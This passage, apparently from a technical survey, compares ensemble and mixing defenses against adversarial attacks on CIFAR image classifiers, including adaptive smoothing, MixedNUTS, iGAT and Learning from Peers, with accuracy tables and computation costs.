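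The mixing network is a modified attack detector, and attack detectors have often failed. Carlini and Wagner defeated the original design by attacking the detector and the classifier together. Bai and colleagues therefore include attacks in training that are also designed to lower α. Their training loss combines the mixture's cross-entropy with a term that trains the mixing network to give more weight to the right classifier. They need the second term because the robust network seldom fails on the training pictures. It labelled 93% of attacked training pictures correctly, but only 46% of attacked test pictures.

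The results depend heavily on the attacks used in training. On CIFAR-100, a mixing network trained only on PGD attacks that could not use its gradients gave 83.99% clean accuracy and 23.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training on the stronger APGD attacks lowered clean accuracy to 80.90% but raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.94%. A developer who wants a guarantee can set a lower limit on α so that the margin argument still applies.

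The table gives results for four pairs of networks. The robust accuracies are from AutoAttack. For the mixtures with the 2019 TRADES network and the older CIFAR-100 network, they are from a version of AutoAttack that also attacks the mixing network. The last column gives the attack shares at which the mixture has higher expected accuracy than either network alone, assuming the ordinary network has zero robust accuracy.

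| Data set and robust network | Ordinary, clean | Robust network, clean / robust | Mixture, clean / robust | Mixture is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES from 2019 | 95.28% | 84.92% / 53.09% | 91.51% / 42.66% | 8% to 39% |
| CIFAR-10, newer network | 98.50% | 93.25% / 70.69% | 95.23% / 68.06% | 5% to 43% |
| CIFAR-100, older network | 91.38% | 69.17% / 36.98% | 80.90% / 32.80% | 24% to 74% |
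| CIFAR-100, newer network | 91.38% | about 75% / 43% | 85.21% / 38.72% | 14% to about 70% |

The gains are larger on CIFAR-100, where robust networks lag further behind ordinary ones.

The guided network of Cui and colleagues is a useful comparison for the first row because it has the same design as the 2019 TRADES network. It is less accurate on clean images (88.22%) but ten points more robust, so its expected accuracy is higher once attackers alter more than about 24% of inputs.

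*MixedNUTS* (2024), the successor to adaptive smoothing, removes the mixing network. It passes the robust network's raw scores through a fixed nonlinear formula with three parameters, which makes the network more confident where it tends to be right. A grid search sets these parameters and a single α without any training. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, almost two points more robust than adaptive smoothing at the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it reaches 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, two points lower and three points higher than adaptive smoothing, respectively. Some of the difference may come from newer base networks.

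### A mixture without an equilibrium

Neither adaptive smoothing nor *MixedNUTS* uses a payoff matrix or computes an opponent's equilibrium strategy. Attackers appear only in the training of the networks and in the tests. Comparing game-theoretic methods with these two can therefore help show how much the game formulations add.

The fairest way to compare mixing two networks with drawing one at random is to use the same pair for both. Bai and colleagues mixed two WideResNets from the TRADES experiments, an ordinary one with β = 0 and a robust one with β = 6, using a fixed α. One setting gave about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy under PGD-20. To match that clean accuracy, a defender who drew one of the two at random, as in a mixed equilibrium, would have to draw the ordinary network about three quarters of the time, assuming that network is 95% accurate. Robust accuracy would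 then be at most about 25%, even if no alteration fooled both networks.

The blend does better than a random draw because it uses each network's confidence. Randomising is therefore a poor way to combine one accurate and one fragile network, although it may still help with several robust ones.

This approach still involves some game-theoretic reasoning. The margin argument is based on the worst possible alteration and the worst possible behavior of the ordinary network, which is how a leader in a Stackelberg game would reason. The developer also still has to choose α, based on an estimated attack share or a preference.

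### When two averaged networks make fewer errors

Averaging can also help when both networks are robust. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) proves this for ambiguous pairs, which are very similar inputs with different labels. Adversarial training makes such pairs harder to separate because it flattens the network's response to small changes.

For an ambiguous pair a, let R(a, h) be the share of the two inputs that network h gets wrong. The theorem says that, on average over pairs and over networks that meet its conditions,

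$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\big(a,\tfrac12(h_0+h_1)\big)\big]\;<\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(a,h)\big]$$

The same holds if the ensemble takes the higher of the two networks' probabilities for each label. The main condition is that the networks are acceptable on these pairs. To be acceptable, a network must, with a probability of at least 42.5%, label one input of the pair correctly with a score clearly above one half and wrongly give the other input the same label with a lower score. It must also spread the remaining probability thinly over the other labels.

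Much as in the margin argument, when the two networks' probabilities are averaged, a confident correct answer from one outweighs a hesitant mistake from the other. For example, if one network gives the correct label 80% and the other gives it 45%, the average is 62.5% and the ensemble is right.

The theorem covers only two networks, both simple multilayer perceptrons, and Deng and Mu name this as a limitation. A more serious limitation is that the inputs are fixed in advance, so no attacker responds to the ensemble. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that when an attacker responds, an averaged ensemble can be less robust than its worst member.

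Deng and Mu also propose a training method, iGAT, which attacks the whole ensemble and usually assigns each adversarial example to a network that already handles it well. In an ensemble of eight, the best network receives the example about half the time. Adding iGAT to an earlier method, ADP, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.14% to 84.96% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.53% to 40.36%. Reversing the assignment rule lowered accuracy under PGD by about five points. With other ensembles, the gains were often below one point, and in one case AutoAttack accuracy fell.

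### Three networks that learn from disagreement

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, train three small networks, a, b and c, whose average output decides the label. If b and c disagree about a picture, a has the deciding vote, so the method makes a concentrate on that picture. With x̃ for the attacked picture and p for a network's probability of the correct label, the loss for a is

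$$\text{CE}\big(f_a(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda\,e^{\lambda|p_b(x)-p_c(x)|}\,\big|f_a(x)-y\big|^2+\mu\,e^{\mu|p_b(\tilde x)-p_c(\tilde x)|}\,\big|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\big|^2$$

The clean term has weight λ and the robust term has weight μ. Each weight sets the balance between the terms and also appears in an exponent. Raising μ from 1 to 5 therefore multiplies the last term by five where b and c agree, but by about 82 where one gives the correct label a probability of 90% and the other 20%.

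| Weights | CIFAR-10, clean / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 5, μ = 1 | 89.14% / 46.74% | 63.90% / 24.16% |
| λ = 1, μ = 5 | 85.74% / 51.75% | 59.90% / 27.72% |

On CIFAR-10, the second setting has higher expected accuracy if attackers alter more than about 40% of inputs.

Li and colleagues also varied each weight separately. As expected, raising λ increased clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. Raising μ from 2 to 6 improved accuracy under weak attacks such as PGD, slightly reduced it under AutoAttack, and did not lower clean accuracy. The five-point difference in the table therefore probably comes mostly from the lower λ. A developer who tuned μ with PGD would be misled.

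Most of the method's lead over earlier ensembles was also present without the two added terms, which take account of disagreements between the networks. Under PGD-20, the full method scored 59.25%, against 51.44% for the best earlier method. The same three networks scored 56.36% without either term, when trained on attacks against the ensemble with a separate optimiser for each network.

### The cost of running several networks

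| Design | Networks to train | Networks to run per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Concurrent Training | Two | One |
| Natural guide | Two | One |
| Adaptive smoothing | One, if the two classifiers exist | Three |
| *MixedNUTS* | None, if the two classifiers exist | Two |
| *Learning from Peers* | Three or four | Three or four |

In Adversarial Concurrent Training, the natural network adds roughly a tenth to the computation if it is the same size as the robust network. PGD runs the robust network ten times to build each attack, while the natural network processes the clean image only once.

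Combining networks that are already trained reduces the training needed, but the combined classifier takes more resources to run. Adaptive smoothing with the newer CIFAR-10 network has 567 million parameters, and *MixedNUTS* has 500 million. Leaving out the mixing network, as *MixedNUTS* does, doesn't guarantee a faster classifier, because the choice of base networks affects speed more. *MixedNUTS* needs about 29% more computation per picture than adaptive smoothing on CIFAR-10 and 8% less on CIFAR-100.

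Adding members to an ensemble brings diminishing returns. When Li and colleagues increased an ensemble from three networks to four, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 1 to 1.5 points, while training time and computation increased significantly.

Sharing most of the network and duplicating only its last layer takes less computation than combining two full networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) combines an ordinary last layer, which is accurate but sensitive to small changes, with one that labels a picture by its distance from a typical example of each class. In the first version, the ordinary layer's predicted labels determined those typical examples. That version's apparent robustness came only from the step that picks the most probable label, which gives an attack no useful gradient. The final design mixes in a second kind of typical example and comes with its own test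 for genuine robustness.
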